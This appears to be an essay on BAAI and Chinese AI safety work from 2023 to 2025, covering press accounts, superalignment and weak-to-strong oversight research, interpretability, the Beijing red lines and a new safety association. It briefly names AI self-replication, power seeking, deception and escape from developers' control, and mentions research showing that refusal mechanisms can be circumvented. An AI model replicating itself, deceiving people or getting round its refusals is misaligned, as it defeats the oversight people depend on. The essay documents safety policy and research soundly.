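Chinese readers could get written accounts quickly. The technology site PingWest published a summary of LeCun's talk, *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), on the day he gave it. The summary is the closest thing to a Chinese transcript that can be compared with an English account, although the talk was not part of the alignment forum. It mostly matches Synced's report, including LeCun's description of current systems as specialised and fragile (专门化和脆弱). PingWest dropped the first half of the talk's title, "From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence". It also misplaced a "therefore" (因此), which makes the fixed number of computing steps in current systems appear to result from their mistakes. LeCun's point was that the fixed number of steps contributes to their poor reasoning.

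The English accounts have errors too. Synced quotes Altman as calling for "API governance" and "API safety", where he must have meant AGI, and Hinton as talking about "manipulating electrodes" instead of electorates. Global Times quotes Altman as saying that the potential upside "isn't one", just before he describes how AI will make everyone better off. Russell's remarks were translated twice, since Longport's English version comes from Wallstreetcn's Chinese. It quotes him as saying of language models that "we don't know why it brings wealth", which makes no sense in a passage about how they work.

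News outlets also emphasized different parts of the event. Global Times, a state newspaper, focused on international cooperation. It paired Altman's appeal with criticism of American chip sanctions, and quoted Tegmark's praise for China's Global Security Initiative, one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy programmes. It mentioned the risk of extinction and named Hinton, but left out his argument. The Star ran a Bloomberg report that led with Altman's call for China to help shape safety rules. Wallstreetcn gave much more space to the disagreements and doubts in the dialogue between Russell and Yao.

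None of these outlets quoted Huang on safety, although he ran the laboratory that hosted the conference. The Chinese researchers in the technical sessions got even less attention. A BAAI Hub transcript would add the most to coverage of these speakers, because the press had already covered the famous foreigners.

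## How did the coverage change between the forum and 2025?

After the 2023 forum, BAAI moved from hosting speeches about AI safety to co-hosting a 2024 meeting where scientists agreed on limits for AI and, in 2025, helping to found China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Chinese research on alignment also grew quickly in these years. It is unclear whether BAAI Hub's articles changed too. No Hub articles on superalignment, interpretability or the Peking University alignment survey have turned up, and no Hub interviews with safety researchers. Without these, or a count of the Hub's articles by topic, any claim about a trend in its coverage rests on examples from elsewhere.

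### Alignment research in China

In July 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. Leike explained on the AXRP podcast, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. As with the scalable oversight Altman had suggested, people would still have to check that first system themselves.

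The team's best-known experiment, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), used a small model to represent human supervisors and a large one to represent superhuman AI. The researchers trained GPT-4 on error-prone answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, then measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 could still close. Suppose the small model scores 60% on a test and the large one would score 80% after training on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three-quarters of the gap.

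GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, even on hard problems where the small model failed, so it did not simply copy the small model's mistakes. But the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system will often lack. GPT-4 had also been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so it may already have known much of what the small model was used to teach it. Skills that no human has written about could be harder to draw out. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left, with more than three of its four years left.

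Chinese companies were following this work. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Tencent published a report that winter with a full chapter on aligning large models with human values, which mentioned the resources OpenAI had committed to superalignment. Tang Jie, who had led BAAI's WuDao project and was now chief scientist of the start-up Zhipu AI, said he was working on superalignment too, but Zhipu had not yet published any papers on it.

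In early 2025, Chinese groups published research on how to supervise AI models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a January paper from Alibaba in which two strong models debate a question and a weak model learns from the debate to be a better supervisor. In a March paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, people judge a critique of an AI's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. In the experiments, people often found this easier and did it more accurately. But current models had difficulty critiquing their own work in the same way, so people can't yet hand much of the job over to them.

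Concordia AI credits neither paper to BAAI. Nor does Beijing Normal University list BAAI among the institutions behind Beijing's superalignment laboratory.

Interpretability attracted less Chinese work. Chris Olah, who took part in the 2023 forum, co-authored one of the field's best-known results, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). The Anthropic team trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few features out of millions. One feature, for example, represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning a feature up changed what the model wrote, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour and is not just a convenient label. This doesn't show that the features fully account for what the model is doing.

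In the same month, Concordia AI's 2024 report found that Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, up from six a month in the previous seven months. Alignment was the most popular subject. Interpretability was much less common, partly because Concordia AI left out the many Chinese interpretability papers that studied smaller models.

By early 2025 some Chinese interpretability work had practical uses. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that certain components respond to unsafe prompts in models that handle images and text. They used these components to build a detector that cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%. But a team from Hong Kong, Harbin and Microsoft studied how models refuse harmful requests and showed that someone could use the same kind of knowledge to get round the refusals.

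Chinese readers who wanted an overview of the field no longer had to wait for a translation. Ji and colleagues wrote their survey with beginners in mind and set up a website with tutorials and collections of papers. They divide the field into forward alignment, training a system to behave as people intend, and backward alignment, checking that it does and governing its use.

Criticism may have been harder to find than introductions. Karson Elmgren writes in Logogram that the safety views of senior Chinese scientists don't seem to have faced the hard debate that is normal on LessWrong, an English-language forum. One reader replied by asking whether someone should make an "Alignment Forum But WeChat", after the site where alignment researchers post and criticise each other's work. That reader seems not to have seen BAAI Hub as such a forum.

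### The Beijing red lines

BAAI's largest contribution in this period was probably to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at Ditchley Park in October 2023. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research group FAR.AI, hosted it with BAAI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao took part, along with BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and his successor, Huang Tiejun.

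The participants agreed on five things that AI systems must not do:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- help people develop weapons
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

They also wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. The signatories included BAAI's leaders, the head of Zhipu AI and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's head of research. The statement therefore had support from people in industry as well as academics, but it did not bind their employers.

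Some of these lines are much easier to police than others. A cyberattack leaves evidence, and a laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Deception is harder to police because a false answer may be a mistake, and telling the two apart requires some idea of what the model has represented internally. Interpretability research addresses that question, and it was the area where Chinese research was thinnest. Power seeking is a matter of degree, since a useful AI agent needs some access to money, accounts or computers.

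Premier Li Qiang had already spoken at Davos that January about lines AI must not cross, so the idea of red lines was not new to Chinese politics when the dialogue took place. The dialogue added a specific list, signed by Chinese scientists. BAAI stayed involved afterwards, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed both the Beijing statement and one from a later meeting in Venice, according to the list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

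BAAI's priorities looked different when it presented to Premier Li, who visited AI laboratories around the time of China's annual legislative meeting that March. Concordia AI found only one brief reference to AI safety in the public materials from his visits and those of the head of the state planning agency. It was on a slide BAAI had prepared for Li.

### The 2024 conference and a Chinese safety institute

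The BAAI Conference held another safety forum in June 2024. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, speakers at the 2023 and 2024 forums included Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and the subjects included responsible scaling policies. In these policies, companies commit to test their models for severe risks and add safeguards as the risks grow. Such policies were still new in 2024, so the conference was keeping up with the debate abroad.

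One panel there was more clearly connected to later events. Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that China might create one until this panel, when several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark. Their enthusiasm may have been partly courtesy to a foreign guest. The following month, however, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai were soon competing to become the national institute.

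The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. BAAI was a founding member but did not end up running it. Singer and colleagues describe the association as a coalition to represent China abroad and advise the government. Unlike the British institute, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address was at Tsinghua University. The panel may have helped make the idea respectable, but there is no evidence that it led to the association.

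In its founding document, the association calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warnings about AI that may threaten human existence. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, so foreign and Chinese readers got a slightly different emphasis. The association's website was only in English, although Concordia AI reports that Chinese state media covered the launch extensively.

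A month after the launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List. Singer and colleagues warn that this could make it harder for foreigners to deal with the association's members, but they don't document any foreign speaker withdrawing from a BAAI event because of the listing. American export rules generally exempt what a speaker presents at a conference open to the public, so a public talk in Beijing raises fewer legal problems than testing a model with BAAI's engineers would. Some American institutions may still prefer to stay away. BAAI has also had technical partners outside the United States. Singapore, for example, has worked with it on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

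None of these accounts describes the safety sessions at the 2025 conference, so they can't show whether the list changed who came or what they discussed.

### What BAAI's leaders told interviewers

The known interviews from this period were with BAAI's own leaders. The Financial Times interviewed Zhang Hongjiang for *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI*, published in June 2024, soon after the conference. The headline quotes him as saying that AI systems "should never be able to deceive humans", which is close to one of the Beijing red lines.

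The first two dialogues called for governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. According to Concordia AI's 2024 report, Zhang, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the Tsinghua dean Zhang Yaqin have each supported a lower minimum for companies, between 10% and 20%. Even 10% would have been a large increase for most laboratories.

In a mid-2025 interview, which Logogram describes without naming the outlet, Huang was asked whether it was contradictory to push for both more capable AI and safer AI. Huang replied that people shouldn't blunt a spear because they fear it is too sharp, and should build stronger shields instead. The reply plays on the Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, which combines the characters for spear and shield. The word comes from a fable about a merchant who claims to sell a spear that can pierce anything and a shield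 that nothing can pierce.

The spear-and-shield comparison suits some dangers better than others. If criminals use AI to break into computers, defenders can use AI to find and fix the weaknesses first. But if an AI system escapes its developers' control, the spear is itself the attacker, and people would need a shield against something they may not understand. Huang had raised this problem himself at the 2023 forum. A stronger shield doesn't obviously solve it unless it includes ways of controlling the AI from the start.

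Huang had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and Elmgren finds no sign that he regretted it. The two positions are compatible if a pause is meant to give defences time to catch up, which is roughly what the letter proposed, but not if Huang now thinks that slowing down is always the wrong response. In the same interview he said the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which came out that August. Elmgren calls Huang's explanation implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model.

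Elsewhere Huang has distinguished sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. Sudden dangers frighten people into acting, while gradual ones can do great harm before anyone measures it. He puts the flood of low-quality AI writing in the second group. He has also said people should invest as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, but doubted they would.

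### Did BAAI do the work?

BAAI's record gives some reason for that doubt. Elmgren judges that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, which is consistent with Concordia AI's findings in 2024. Concordia AI identified 11 Chinese groups with at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more papers on the safety of advanced AI in the previous year. Its report names mostly university groups, along with Shanghai AI Lab and ByteDance, but not BAAI.

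A count by institution can miss some of BAAI's work because its senior people often also hold university posts. Huang, for example, did not list BAAI as an affiliation on the 2021 paper about the dangers of AGI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* still treats that paper as one of the two most important pieces of technical safety work by BAAI or people linked to it, which suggests that the full list was short.

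The safety section of FlagEval, BAAI's platform for testing models, includes tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks or other crimes, or reveal private information. Other tests check for political offences, such as harming the national image or slandering the Communist Party. As of October 2024, none tested whether a model could cause harm autonomously or escape human control, for example by copying itself to servers its developer doesn't control. Yet BAAI's leaders had signed a statement seven months earlier that made autonomous replication a red line.

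BAAI has also done less visible work on standards. Its chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, chairs an international working group on how to evaluate large language models, with safety as one of four principles. Huang represents BAAI as a vice-chair of an AI anquan committee at a cybersecurity association. Concordia AI expected that committee to focus on cybersecurity and on what models are allowed to say. BAAI's FlagSafe platform dates from May 2026, so it is not evidence against the criticism for these years.

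The criticism is therefore mostly right about research. It is less fair to BAAI as a whole, which also brought Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Chinese laboratories to agree on a list of red lines. Few other Chinese institutions could have done that. But red lines need tests, and BAAI already had a testing platform on which to build them.
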